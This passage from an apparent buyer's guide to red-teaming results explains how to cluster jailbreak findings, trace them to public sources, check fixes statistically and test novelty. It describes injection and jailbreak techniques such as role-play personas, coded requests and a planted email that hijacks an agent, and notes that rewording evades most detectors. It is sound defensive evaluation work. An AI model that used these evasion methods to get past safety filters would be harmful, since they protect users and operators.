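A similarity score is useful only if the buyer knows what counts as high. Published thresholds don't transfer well because each applies to a particular embedding model or formula. Jiang and colleagues treated two attacks as different if their similarity was below 0.75, Dziemian and colleagues linked attacks above 0.8, and Wang and colleagues used 0.68 for their weighted score. Even with one model, Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 could work for algebra questions but miss rephrased sociology questions, while 0.4 would produce many false matches in algebra.

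The buyer can set its own threshold using pairs of prompts that it already knows to be related or unrelated. It could build these pairs the way Farzam and colleagues built their training data. They paired prompts that had the same framing but different goals, which the buyer would count as related because they use the same technique. They also paired prompts that had the same goal but different framings, which the buyer would count as unrelated. The related pairs should include reworded versions of the same framing, since identical wording would make the test too easy.

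In a hypothetical test with 100 pairs of each kind, the results might be as follows.

| Similarity of at least | Related pairs linked | Unrelated pairs linked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 41 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 68 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 86 | 19 |
| 0.6 | 95 | 44 |

Two thresholds work better than any single one. The buyer can provisionally link pairs that score 0.9 or above, leave pairs below 0.6 unlinked, and have a person read those in between, which in this test means reading 97 of the 200 pairs. With a single threshold of 0.9, the buyer misses 59 of the related pairs, and at 0.6 the buyer links almost half of the unrelated ones.

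A person is needed because even a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that two items are the same. Among Spiesberger and colleagues' pairs with a similarity above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were true duplicates. An AI judge can do some of the reading, as it did for them, but its decisions need checking. They labelled 190 pairs by hand and found that their judge wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. But when one problem covered only part of another, it missed 17% of the duplicates on one test and 30% on the other. An AI judge could similarly miss a public technique that a vendor's prompt combines with several others.

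The reader should also see some pairs that scored too low to link. Wang and colleagues had an AI reviewer examine 72 pairs from within their groups, without telling it the scores, and it agreed that all 72 shared a template. But they didn't include pairs from different groups, so the check couldn't show how many links they had missed.

False links become a much bigger problem when the buyer searches a large collection. Comparing 150 prompts with 2,000 public ones produces 300,000 pairs, nearly all of them unrelated. If 1% of unrelated pairs score above the threshold, the search will return about 3,000 false links. It is more practical to judge only the 20 or so public prompts closest to each finding. Checking just the closest one can miss duplicates. For one of Spiesberger and colleagues' tests, the closest text was a duplicate for 28% of problems, but 76% had a duplicate somewhere in the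 top 100 from each training dataset.

### From prompts to clusters

After merging the near-copies, the buyer groups the remaining prompts by technique. A program can propose the groups by linking every pair above the similarity threshold, but this can chain unrelated prompts together. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one group, even if A and C have nothing in common. Wang and colleagues flagged 15 of their 4,588 groups for possible chaining, including the largest, which had 146 members. A person can catch most of these cases by reading the two least similar prompts in each group.

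Dziemian and colleagues found their 27 strategies by grouping descriptions of techniques instead of the prompts themselves. An earlier stage of their grouping had nearly 1,000 clusters, so the same attacks could be counted as 27 techniques or nearly 1,000. The buyer and vendor should agree on the level of detail before counting, for example by deciding whether a librarian persona and a sea captain persona are one technique or two.

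Many attacks also fit more than one cluster. Dziemian and colleagues' attempts used four of the 27 strategies on average, and in *Guarding the Guardrails* role-play appeared 331 times as part of a combination. If the buyer files every prompt that contains any role-play under role-play, one huge cluster will hide the other techniques. A better method is to give each combination its own cluster and list its parts, so that each success belongs to exactly one cluster and the totals add up.

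### Searching dated sources

The buyer now searches for each cluster in public collections, open-source tools and research papers. A source counts only if it was public before the vendor's attack. The date on a web page may not show this, because people add prompts to old repositories. The repository's change history or an archived copy is better evidence. For a paper, the buyer uses the date of the earliest version that contains the technique.

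Searching by name can fail because people give the same technique different names. It helps to search for what each part of an attack does, using components like those in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*. For example, a search for "a fake message from the system's operator" will find more than a search for the vendor's brand name.

If a public source contains only some parts of a combination, the buyer should leave the cluster unmatched and record which parts the source contains. Otherwise a new combination of known techniques would be counted as matched.

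### What a match proves

A match shows that the technique was public before the vendor used it, but not that the vendor copied it. People who attack similar models find similar weaknesses, and many of them have read the same forums and papers.

Prompt injection itself is an example of related work developing separately under different names. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, written by an employee of the security company Preamble, says that his team discovered it early and called it "command injection". Simon Willison independently introduced the name "prompt injection" shortly afterwards. Preamble has an interest in being credited with an early discovery, but the two names still mean that a search for one could miss work that used the other.

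The agent competition is a less clear case. Dziemian and colleagues found five clusters of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios. Four clusters each came from a single participant, but nine people contributed to the fifth. The researchers suggest that participants may have converged on similar templates because they knew the same techniques. Some may also have shared prompts, and it isn't possible to tell from the texts alone which happened.

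Wang and colleagues compared two sources of skills that had no files in common. Templates found in both still covered 42% of one source and 63% of the other. They are also cautious, and say this overlap doesn't support a claim of copying.

A long passage that matches word for word would be stronger evidence of copying, especially if both versions have the same spelling mistakes or an unfilled placeholder. Even then, the vendor may have written the public version itself. The buyer can ask, but it can grade the attack without an answer. A known technique can still reach grade 3 on the five-grade scale if the vendor's records show how the vendor adapted it to the buyer's system.

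Failing to find a match is weaker evidence than finding one. The technique may have circulated in a private chat group, in a language the buyer didn't search, or in a collection that isn't public. Most of the successful attacks from the agent competition, for instance, remain unpublished. The search may also have missed a public source.

The buyer can estimate how often the search misses a public technique by planting known cases. Someone who isn't doing the search takes 50 techniques from the collection of public sources, rewords them and mixes them in with the vendor's prompts. If the search traces 45 of them, it finds about 90% of what is in the collection. The test doesn't cover techniques missing from the collection.

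### An invented report

In an invented example, the owner of the bookshop chatbot hires a vendor to test the chatbot's rule against revealing how a novel ends. The vendor reports 400 successes in 5,000 attempts, a rate of 8%. The owner rereads the 400 answers and confirms that each gives away an ending. Plain questions about the same novels, repeated as often as the vendor tried, never get the chatbot to reveal an ending.

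Many of the 400 successful prompts differ only in the title of the novel. After the owner removes the titles and merges the near-copies, 150 distinct prompts remain, in 40 clusters. The owner compares the clusters first with a baseline run of free tools, using versions released before the vendor's test, and then with public collections and papers.

| Result | Clusters | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| The free tools got through with the same technique | 19 | 250 |
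| The free tools did not, but an earlier public source contains the technique | 9 | 90 |
| **Total matched** | **28** | **340** |
| **No match** | **12** | **60** |

Twelve of the 40 clusters are unmatched, so the vendor could truthfully say that 30% of its techniques have no known public source, while a critic could point out that 85% of its findings use public techniques. The figures differ because a matched cluster contains about 12 successes on average and an unmatched one contains five. To learn which techniques work best, the owner would also have to sort the 4,600 failed attempts into the same clusters.

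The 12 unmatched clusters probably include some public techniques. If the owner's search finds 90% of the techniques in the public sources, as it did in the planted test, 28 matches suggest that about 31 clusters are public techniques (28 ÷ 0.9). The search would then have missed about three of the 12, and more if the vendor's prompts are harder to trace than the planted ones. The estimate doesn't identify which three, so all 12 need further testing. The 28 matched clusters need a different check, because a years-old technique can still work on a system that its owner believed was fixed.

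## Checking whether a known attack has already been fixed

An attack is fixed if it used to work on a named system and, after a change to that system, no longer works in a stated number of tries. A programmer can usually fix a bug in ordinary software by correcting the faulty lines of code, but no single line makes the librarian prompt work on a language model. The model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, so someone has to change something broader and then test whether the attack still works.

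### What a fix changes

One update can combine several kinds of fix. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an update to the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. OpenAI's automated attacker had found a new class of prompt injections. In one example, a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the model against such attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it.

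| Fix | What changes | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The model itself | The model's developer, or a buyer that runs an open model |
| Input or output filter | A separate program that blocks suspicious prompts or answers | Both, since a buyer can add filters to the developer's |
| System instructions | The text the model reads before the user's message | The buyer for its own chatbot, the developer for a finished product such as Atlas |
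| Narrower tool permissions | What an agent can read or do | The buyer, and sometimes its users |

Buyers who rent a model can rarely retrain it. OpenAI has offered customers limited further training, but according to its *Deprecations*, even active customers won't be able to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Buyers who can't retrain have to rely on the last three kinds of fix or wait for the developer.

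Tool permissions limit what an agent can do after an attack has fooled it. If the Atlas agent can't send email without the user's approval, the planted message may still mislead it, but the user has a chance to stop the email. A test of an agent should therefore record separately whether the model followed the malicious instruction and whether the agent completed the action.

### Rerunning the attack on two versions

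To check a matched attack, the buyer reruns it on the dated model version that the vendor tested and on the version the buyer uses now. The buyer tests each version with the buyer's filters on and off, keeping the harmful requests, judge and system prompt the same. If the buyer has changed the system prompt since the vendor's test, it should test the old and new prompts separately, because the new instructions could be the fix.

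The buyer should send the model both the vendor's prompt and the public prompt it matched, because the vendor may have reworded the original and a fix could block only one of them.

| Vendor's version, filters off | Current version, filters off | Current version, filters on | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | Fails | The developer changed the model or its own filters |
| Works | Works | Fails | Only the buyer's filters stop the attack |
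| Works | Works | Works | Nobody has fixed it |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The rerun hasn't reproduced the vendor's finding |

The remaining run uses the vendor's version with the buyer's filters on. It shows whether those filters would be enough if the weakness returned in a later model.

If an attack fails on every version tested, including the one where the vendor reported a success, the test may be broken, so the failures don't show that the attack has been fixed. CAISI, for example, had to repair various bugs in AgentDojo's stock scenarios during its own experiments.

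The buyer also needs to know which version of the model the vendor used. Anthropic says it doesn't change the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. But for models before its 4.6 generation, it also offers short names that point to the most recent dated version, so if the vendor logged only the short name, the buyer may not be able to tell which version it used.

Old model versions don't stay available for long. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, three months for specialized variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. It plans to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. A buyer whose vendor tested that version has until then to rerun the attacks, unless OpenAI agrees to keep it running on dedicated capacity.

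### How many failures are enough

Suppose an attack fails n times in a row. As in the time-split test, the upper limit on its true success rate p, at 95% confidence, is the rate that gives such a run a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack fails in all 20 tries, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. An attack that works one time in eight would fail 20 times in a row about 7% of the time.

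| Tries without a success | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The first row matters because garak asks for three answers per prompt under NVIDIA's default settings. A clean result on one prompt in a default scan is therefore almost no evidence of a fix, but the user can raise the number of answers.

The buyer can choose the number of tries from how well the attack worked on the vendor's version. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success if nothing has changed, it needs

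n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

tries, rounded up. An attack that used to work half the time needs only five. One that worked 10% of the time needs 29, and one that worked 5% of the time needs 59. If a weak attack succeeded once in 20 tries on the old version and never in 20 on the new one, the difference could easily be luck.

The formula assumes that the tries are independent. If the buyer turns the model's randomness off, 20 tries may produce the same answer 20 times and should then count as one try. The buyer should use the settings its customers get and start a new conversation for each try.

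A buyer who checks many attacks at once may also wrongly conclude that some working ones have been fixed. If 28 attacks each still worked 5% of the time and the buyer tried each one 20 times, about ten would fail on every try, because 0.95^20 is about 36%.

### Trying other wordings

Even 300 failed attempts are weak evidence about wordings the buyer didn't try, because a filter may recognize only the opening sentence of a famous prompt.

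In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) give a useful method for checking whether a known attack has been fixed. For each harmful prompt that had worked on a model, they had another model write 19 variants: ten paraphrases, two translations, three with changed punctuation, three with spelling or grammar mistakes, and one with upper and lower case swapped. They then repaired the target model and tested it on the original prompt and all 19 variants.

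A buyer can use the same mix but should reword the technique and leave the harmful request unchanged. For the bookshop chatbot, the buyer would change how the prompt introduces the librarian, not which novel it asks about. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) use a related check in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They separate a suspected jailbreak from its request, attach it to several other harmful questions, and see whether the model answers those too. This helps confirm that the technique works and that the model wouldn't have answered the first request without it.

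The buyer should also run the variants on the vendor's version. Before any repair, the models in Canesse and colleagues' main test refused 18% to 40% of the originals and variants, even though the originals had been confirmed to work. Rewording can stop an attack from working, so a variant that fails on both versions isn't evidence of a fix.

Trying 20 wordings once each gives the same 14% limit as trying one wording 20 times, but the limit then applies to the average over wordings of that kind.

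### How far fixes reach

Measurements show that the type of fix makes a large difference, although papers that propose new defences, such as *DoubtProbe* (2026) and *GuardrailAgent* (2026), often describe existing ones as too narrow.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether a developer that has seen one successful example of a jailbreak can quickly block others like it. The researchers tested six attack strategies, including PAIR, ciphers and a method that leads the model towards a forbidden topic over several turns. For each strategy, a language model used one successful example to generate up to 1,000 similar prompts with different harmful requests. The researchers used these and harmless prompts to build five kinds of defence for systems based on GPT-4o and two smaller open models.

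The best defence was a filter trained further on the generated prompts. It reduced the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%, or more than 240-fold. It also reduced the success rate of variants it hadn't seen by an average of 93.6%, or more than 15-fold. For instance, the cipher examples it had seen shifted letters or replaced them with numbers, while the unseen variant used Morse code.

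The extra prompts made the filter much more effective. When the researchers trained it only on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both sets. When they trained it on the full set of generated prompts, the rate was 1.3%. A defence that searched for text patterns also did well against familiar attacks, but weakened much more against the variants. Asking how a developer built a fix can therefore help a buyer judge how many variants it is likely to stop.

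Peng and colleagues chose the variants themselves, and they acknowledge that attackers who know how the defence works may be able to design attacks that get around it. The method also depends on spotting a jailbreak soon after people start using it. That may be good enough for the bookshop, where the first few successful attacks spoil a few novels, but not for a system where a single answer could cause serious harm.

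Developers can update filters more often than they can retrain a model. Retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks, according to Piet and colleagues. They tested filters on prompts from February to December 2023, some of them from the same collection as the *Do Anything Now* study. A filter trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. In a comparison over the whole period, retraining the filter every week reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless prompts.

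The weekly retraining needed no new human labels because the researchers trained the filter on its own classifications of each week's prompts. This worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually, and Piet and colleagues say it fails against completely new attacks. They also assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the filter. Their results are good evidence that old fixes become less effective over time, but weak evidence about how well a filter works against a determined attacker.

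Filters that read the model's answer may catch more attacks than those that read only the prompt. The librarian, the sea captain and the question in Morse code look different, but they are all attempts to get the chatbot to reveal an ending. A filter that recognises endings could stop all three, unless the answer is also in code. However, it may have to hold back the answer while it checks.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that judges answers in the context of the whole conversation. Filters that use little compute screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to filters that use more. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack got the system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The system refused only 0.05% of production traffic. These results are impressive, but they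 come from the company's own test, which wouldn't have counted an attack as successful if it got detailed answers to only seven of the eight questions.

OpenAI has adopted what it calls a rapid response loop for Atlas, in which it targets each new class of successful attack with further training and other safeguards. Its post gives no attack success rates from before or after the update, so customers can't tell how many of these attacks the update stops. OpenAI also says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

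A fix can also make a model refuse harmless questions. Canesse and colleagues tested four methods that push a model's internal activations towards refusal without retraining it. On four small open models, the repaired versions refused 58.5% to 95.6% of the original prompts and their variants. The unrepaired models answered at least 97% of harmless questions that shared the wording or structure of the harmful ones, while the repaired models answered between 28% and 96%.

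A general test can miss this damage. One repair lowered a model's score on a standard exam by 0.07 percentage points but reduced the share of harmless questions it answered by 26 points. A chatbot that refuses every question about plot will resist the librarian prompt but be of little use to customers, so the bookshop's owner should follow any fix with ordinary questions, such as whether a novel has a sequel or who its narrator is.

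### The case for replaying old attacks

A regression test reruns old attacks after each change to a system, to find out whether an old weakness has returned. The change may be a new model version, a shorter system prompt or a filter loosened because customers complained about refusals. Providers retire old models, so a company that rents its model will sometimes need to switch versions and repeat the test, even if it would rather leave the chatbot alone.

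When the model changes, the buyer should rerun the whole list, including attacks that the previous model always resisted. Canesse and colleagues selected the 50 clearest failures for each of eight models. Of the 309 different prompts on these lists, 241 appeared on only one. Choosing only 50 per model makes the overlap look smaller than it is, but one model's list of weaknesses is still an incomplete guide to another's.

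Replay also takes relatively few requests. Running 28 attacks 20 times each in all four combinations of version and filter takes 2,240. Adding 20 reworded prompts per attack on both versions brings the total to 3,360, less than 5% of the roughly 79,070 requests in a default garak scan. The buyer should keep its own copy of the prompts, settings and results, because testing platforms can close. OpenAI, for example, plans to close its Evals platform, where customers store and run tests, on 30 November 2026, and is directing users to a guide for moving to Promptfoo.

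Old attacks can still work, particularly on models whose developers have put less effort into safety. The security firm KELA reports in *DeepSeek R1 Exposed* (2025) that two role-play jailbreaks from the early days of ChatGPT worked on R1, then the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One, known as the Evil Jailbreak, tells the model to play a character without ethics. The other, Leo, had been highly effective against GPT-3.5 in 2023. A buyer therefore can't assume that a recently released model is protected from old attacks.

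KELA's report includes example answers that show the attacks could work, but it doesn't say how many times KELA tried them or how often they succeeded. The report also advertises KELA's own testing product.

KELA says the Evil Jailbreak no longer works on GPT-4 and GPT-4o "when phrased in its original form", which leaves open whether a reworded version still works. SecurityWeek left out that qualification and reported that the two jailbreaks "have been patched in ChatGPT". A buyer who read only the news story might have seen no reason to test another wording.

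In a more recent and much larger test, Canesse and colleagues sent 15,314 prompts from public collections to eight open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. An automated judge flagged 6,380 of the 122,512 answers, or about 5%, as harmful answers to the request. The researchers then checked 400 of the clearest failures by hand. Many of the prompts are plain harmful requests, so the 5% isn't a success rate for old jailbreak techniques, but it shows that someone using only public lists can still find thousands of apparent failures in open models. The researchers took only one answer per prompt from each model, with randomness off, so repeated tries might have found more.

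Some companies also keep using models that no longer receive updates, which OpenAI calls "legacy" models. These companies can still add filters and change the system prompt, but they shouldn't expect the developer to fix new attacks.

### The 28 matched clusters

In the invented report, the owner of the bookshop chatbot had matched 28 of the vendor's 40 clusters to public sources. Since the vendor's test, the chatbot has moved to a newer model version, and the owner has added a filter that screens customers' questions. The owner first confirms that all 28 techniques still work on the old version with the filter off. The owner then tries each technique on the current system, 20 times as published and then with 20 reworded prompts.

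| Result on the current chatbot | Clusters | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| No longer works, as published or reworded | 19 | Adds it to the regression test |
| Works only when reworded | 6 | Widens the fix and tests again |
| Works as published | 3 | Fixes it immediately |

The 19 clusters in the first row are not the same 19 that the free tools found in the baseline run. The published versions failed on all 380 tries, which puts their average success rate below about 0.8% at 95% confidence. But one attack could still work 14% of the time if the other 18 never do. The owner can call them fixed on the basis of 20 tries each, but should run more tries on any that worked only occasionally on the old version.

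For four of the six clusters in the second row, the published prompt works again when the owner turns the filter off, so the newer model is still vulnerable and the filter apparently blocks only the published wording. The owner can generate many variants of each prompt and train the filter on them, following Peng and colleagues, or add a second filter that checks answers for endings. In the other two clusters, the published prompt fails even without the owner's filter, so the narrow fix is probably the developer's. The owner can report the variants to the developer and use its own filter in the meantime.

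The three clusters in the last row are the most urgent findings among the 28, because an attacker needs no skill to use them. They are unimpressive as research, since one is a copied prompt and the other two are light rewordings of prompts that work just as well in their original form. The free tools found all three in the baseline run, so anyone who can install garak or Promptfoo can find them too. Public prompts can circulate for months, and the owner can't take them offline.

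The owner first uses its filter to block the three published prompts. This takes an afternoon and stops people who paste them in unchanged. The owner then looks for a broader fix and tests it with new rewordings and with ordinary customers' questions. If the chatbot could issue refunds or read customers' addresses, the owner might also switch off those tools until the broader fix passed its tests. If the attack only leaks an ending, the filter is probably enough for the first day.

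## Testing whether an unmatched finding is a new class of attack

The bookshop's owner still has 12 clusters that match no public source. A failed search can't show that an attack is new, so the owner has to find out how each one works. The owner can remove parts of the attack to see which ones matter (ablation), then try the technique on other requests, with different wording and on another model (a generality test). The owner can also try measures that stop known classes of attack (a defence test), and fix the reported example and then check whether its variants still work (a repair test).

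Ablation takes a few hundred messages, while the later tests can take days, so it makes sense to run ablation first and stop testing once the grade is clear. The owner runs the tests on the version of the chatbot that the vendor attacked, with the newer filter off, because they can show what stops the attack only if it works to begin with.

### Ablation

A jailbreak often combines several tactics, and some of them may contribute nothing.

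Suppose an unmatched attack on the bookshop chatbot has a persona, a homemade code and an odd page layout. The owner runs an ablation and gets these results.

| Version of the attack | Successes in 60 tries |
|---|---|
| Complete attack | 36 |
| Without the persona | 35 |
| Without the layout | 37 |
| Without the code | 1 |
| Code alone | 34 |
| Plain request | 0 |

The layout made the attack look original, but the code is what makes it succeed. With 60 tries per version, a gap of fewer than about ten successes could easily be luck, so the small differences between the other versions aren't evidence of a real effect.

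It is better to replace part of a prompt with neutral text of similar length than to delete it. If the rest of the prompt refers to a code that was deleted, the attack may fail because the prompt no longer makes sense.

Removing one part at a time can also mislead when either of two parts is enough to make the attack work. The attack still works when either one is removed, so both look unnecessary. Testing each part by itself shows that each is sufficient.

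A new combination gives the opposite result. Suppose the sea captain prompt alone succeeds once in 60 tries, Morse code alone succeeds twice, and the two together succeed 33 times. If the parts were simply two separate chances of getting through, the expected success rate would be

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 1 − (59/60)(58/60) ≈ 5%

or about three successes in 60. The other 30 come from using the parts together, so the attack passes the test for grade 4, provided no public attack already combines them. The owner should decide beforehand how low a success rate counts as failure, because a part that works 10% of the time could otherwise go either way.

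Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, used a similar two-by-two design to study why detectors miss prompt injections. The instructions sounded either harmful or harmless, though the harmless-sounding ones still hijacked the model's behaviour, and each appeared either alone or inside a document such as an email. Biswas used the same instructions and documents throughout, so that a change in a detector's score would come from one of the two factors. The scores depended on whether the content sounded harmful, not on whether someone had planted an instruction in a document. The experiment covers detectors, not the models they protect, but a buyer can copy the design.

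Testing an agent requires one more control, because some injections tell a model to do something it might do anyway, such as add an emoji to a summary. Biswas also gave the target models the same documents without the injection, measured how often the behaviour appeared, and subtracted that rate.

If a public technique works just as well without the unfamiliar parts, the finding isn't a new class and the owner can stop there. If the attack depends on an unfamiliar part, the owner should investigate that part, though it could still exploit an old weakness, as the homemade code does. The owner should also search public sources again for that part alone, since the unnecessary parts may have hidden a match.

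### Generality

A prompt can succeed because of what it requests rather than the technique it uses. For example, the chatbot might reveal the ending of one novel because the publisher's blurb already reveals it. A vendor could then produce dozens of successful prompts about that novel using a technique that has no effect.

Public attack data can have the same weakness. Tehabsim and colleagues noticed that the published prompts for SAA, the attack that combines a template with a suffix, all carried the same underlying request and differed mainly in the suffix. They built a new set of 850 prompts, each with a different request taken from AdvBench or another public list. They also tested the 850 requests without the suffix, which adds an ablation to the generality test. They didn't retune the suffixes for the new requests, so the set shows how the attack performs when reused unchanged.

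The bookshop's owner could try a technique on 30 other novels and then on an unrelated rule, such as one against recommending rival shops. If it gets past both that rule and the spoiler rule, it probably affects how the chatbot handles rules in general. If it works only on endings, it may still matter to the owner, but it could be exploiting a gap in how the system prompt defines a spoiler.

The next test is to vary the wording. If 20 rewordings all fail, the attack depends on particular text, and the vendor may have found that string by luck. The finding still has value, because some attack algorithms deliberately search for such strings, but the buyer then has to compare it with the output of those algorithms.

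The last step is to try the technique on another model. A technique that works on several models exploits something they share, perhaps a common method of safety training. This doesn't show that the technique is new, because old attacks also carry over between models. Hu and colleagues, for example, rely on this when they select attack prompts by trying them on a small open Llama model, since most of those that succeed there also work on the intended target.

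Failure on a second model is ambiguous too, since that model may be harder to attack. The owner should first check that some known techniques work on it. If none do, the new technique's failure there is no evidence of whether it is general.

### Defence

The owner applies measures that stop the known classes and checks whether they also stop the unmatched attack. Because the five-grade scale defines a class partly by the fix that stops it, this test comes closest to showing whether a finding belongs in grade 5.

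The simplest test is to run the attack through an existing detector. A miss is weak evidence of a new class, because detectors also miss many old attacks.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much detectors depend on having seen similar data. Researchers usually train and test a detector on different prompts from the same collections. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, assembled 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts, about 105,000 prompts in all. Fomin instead tested detectors on each collection after training them only on the others, merging two collections that were nearly the same, which left 17 rounds. The detectors were simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations.

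The main measure was AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was 0.996 in the usual kind of test and 0.912 when the detector's training data included nothing from the collection being tested. Across four models, AUC dropped by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

The results for single collections matter more to a buyer. The Llama-based detector caught 91% of AdvBench's requests without training on them, but only 43% of HarmBench's. A buyer who treated misses as new attacks would have misclassified more than half of HarmBench, a well-known list. The detector caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a public collection of injections against agents, when it used Llama's activations, but none of it when it used those of a small Qwen model.

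One possible reason is that detectors learn to recognise the collection instead of the attack. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which collection a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. However, removing 14 internal features that looked like such shortcuts hardly changed the detector's performance, and Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

Ready-made filters also missed many of the public attacks. The table shows the share that two of Meta's caught in Fomin's tests.

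| Type of public prompt | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 37% | 97% |
| Jailbreaks | 49% | 29% |
| Injections hidden in data | 37% | 27% |

Rewording alone can defeat a detector. Biswas set three released detectors to flag about 1% of harmless prompts, then tested them at that setting on other kinds of data. They missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and dataset. When a program rewrote injections as innocent-looking prose, the detectors missed nearly all of them.

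A detector's confidence doesn't show whether an attack is new either. Biswas's severity score is the average of 1 − p over the attacks a detector missed, where p is the probability it gave that the input was an attack. The score was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and dataset with enough misses to measure, so the detectors rated the attacks they missed as almost certainly harmless, whether or not the attacks were of a familiar kind. A vendor that advertises an attack because a leading filter rated it 99% safe has shown only that the filter is unreliable on such text.

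A more informative test uses a separate filter for each known class, and first measures how well each filter works on its own class. For example, the owner trains one filter on many techniques that put requests into code, but holds out a few of those techniques to test it. The results below are hypothetical.

| Filter trained on | Techniques kept back from that class | Homemade code | Another unmatched attack | Ordinary questions |
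|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 91% blocked | 6% blocked | 4% blocked | 2% blocked |
| Coded requests | 88% blocked | 85% blocked | 3% blocked | 1% blocked |

The filter for coded requests blocks the homemade code almost as often as it blocks unseen techniques from its own class, so the code is probably a variant of that class. Neither filter blocks the other attack much more often than it blocks ordinary questions. The second column shows that both filters did well on unfamiliar techniques from their own classes, which suggests that the attack belongs to a new class and that the filters aren't just bad.

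An answer filter that recognises the endings of novels is no use in this test, because it would stop old and new classes of attack alike. So would any measure that makes the chatbot refuse nearly everything.

Even a good filter is better at showing that an attack belongs to a known class than that it belongs to a new one. If a filter for coded requests stops the attack without blocking everything else, the owner has good reason to put it in that class. If none of the filters stops it, the attack may be new, or the vendor may have adapted an old technique well. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, human participants produced 265 successful attacks against one defence and 178 against another, far too many for each to be a new class.

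### Repair

The repair test starts with the candidate attack instead of the known ones. The owner fixes the example the vendor reported, then checks whether the fix also stops other versions of the attack.

A fix can stop the example just by recognising its text. Hu and colleagues' attack method kept working after its target had safety training against the attacks from an earlier round.

The owner therefore needs two sets of rewordings of the attack, one for building the fix and one for testing it. If there are 100 rewordings, each set can have 50. A different person or model should write the second set, since one writer's rewordings tend to resemble each other. The owner also tests the fix on techniques from the known classes and on ordinary questions.

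| What the fix stops | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the reported prompt | The fix recognises the text, and the underlying weakness remains |
| New variants of the attack, but not known techniques | The variants share a weakness of their own, which supports a new class |
| New variants and one known class | The attack probably belongs to that class |
| Nearly everything, including ordinary questions | The fix is too broad to reveal anything |

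The third row can reveal a mistake in the defence test. A filter trained on old examples of a class may miss an unusual member, while a filter trained on the unusual member catches the old examples. If a fix for either one works on the other, the owner has grounds to treat them as one class.

A failed repair is harder to interpret. An attack that still works after every fix may be new, but reworded versions of old role-play prompts have also survived repairs. The owner does learn from the result how hard the weakness will be to remove, which may matter more than its grade.

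### How discoverers support a claim of novelty

Few buyers will see results from all four tests, and people who publicly announce a new attack they found often offer a different kind of evidence.

OpenAI said in December 2025 that its automated attacker had found a new class of prompt injections against the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for attacks that worked. It can test a draft attack in a simulator, see how the agent would reason and act, and revise the draft. OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outsiders, and it expects having this extra access to help it find attacks before outsiders do.

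The main evidence for novelty is OpenAI's report of strategies that "did not appear in our human red teaming campaign or external reports". A buyer checking unmatched clusters does the same kind of search, though OpenAI could also search its own unpublished attacks. But OpenAI doesn't say which outside reports it searched or how it decided that two strategies were different, so nobody else can repeat the comparison.

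OpenAI also says that most earlier automated red teaming found simple failures, such as making an agent produce a particular phrase or take a single wrong action, while its own attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps. That would be an advance in what an automated attacker can achieve, but it isn't evidence of a new class of attack, because an old technique could also start a long chain of actions if the agent can carry them out.

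The post demonstrates one attack, the email that makes the agent resign on the user's behalf. This shows that the attack worked and why it matters, but not which part of it was new. The post reports no ablation, no comparison with defences against known classes and no results for variants after the repair. An outsider can reasonably believe that OpenAI found something it hadn't seen before, but can't confirm that it was a new class of attack.

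An April 2025 announcement from the security company HiddenLayer has stronger evidence of generality. In *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025) say that their technique works across model designs and safety training methods, and that one prompt can work on all the major models. They list affected models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The forbidden outputs range from information about weapons to the models' own system prompts. If the results are right, the technique passes two parts of the generality test, because it works on unrelated requests and on other models.

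None of that shows the attack is new, since a public technique could pass the same tests. The company describes the attack as a "novel combination" of role-play and a technique it developed itself. Role-play is one of the oldest jailbreak techniques, so any novelty must come from the in-house technique or the combination. If each part fails without the other, the attack belongs in grade 4. If the in-house technique works alone, the owner of an affected system would have to run the defence test on it to see whether it is a new class or a variant of an old one.

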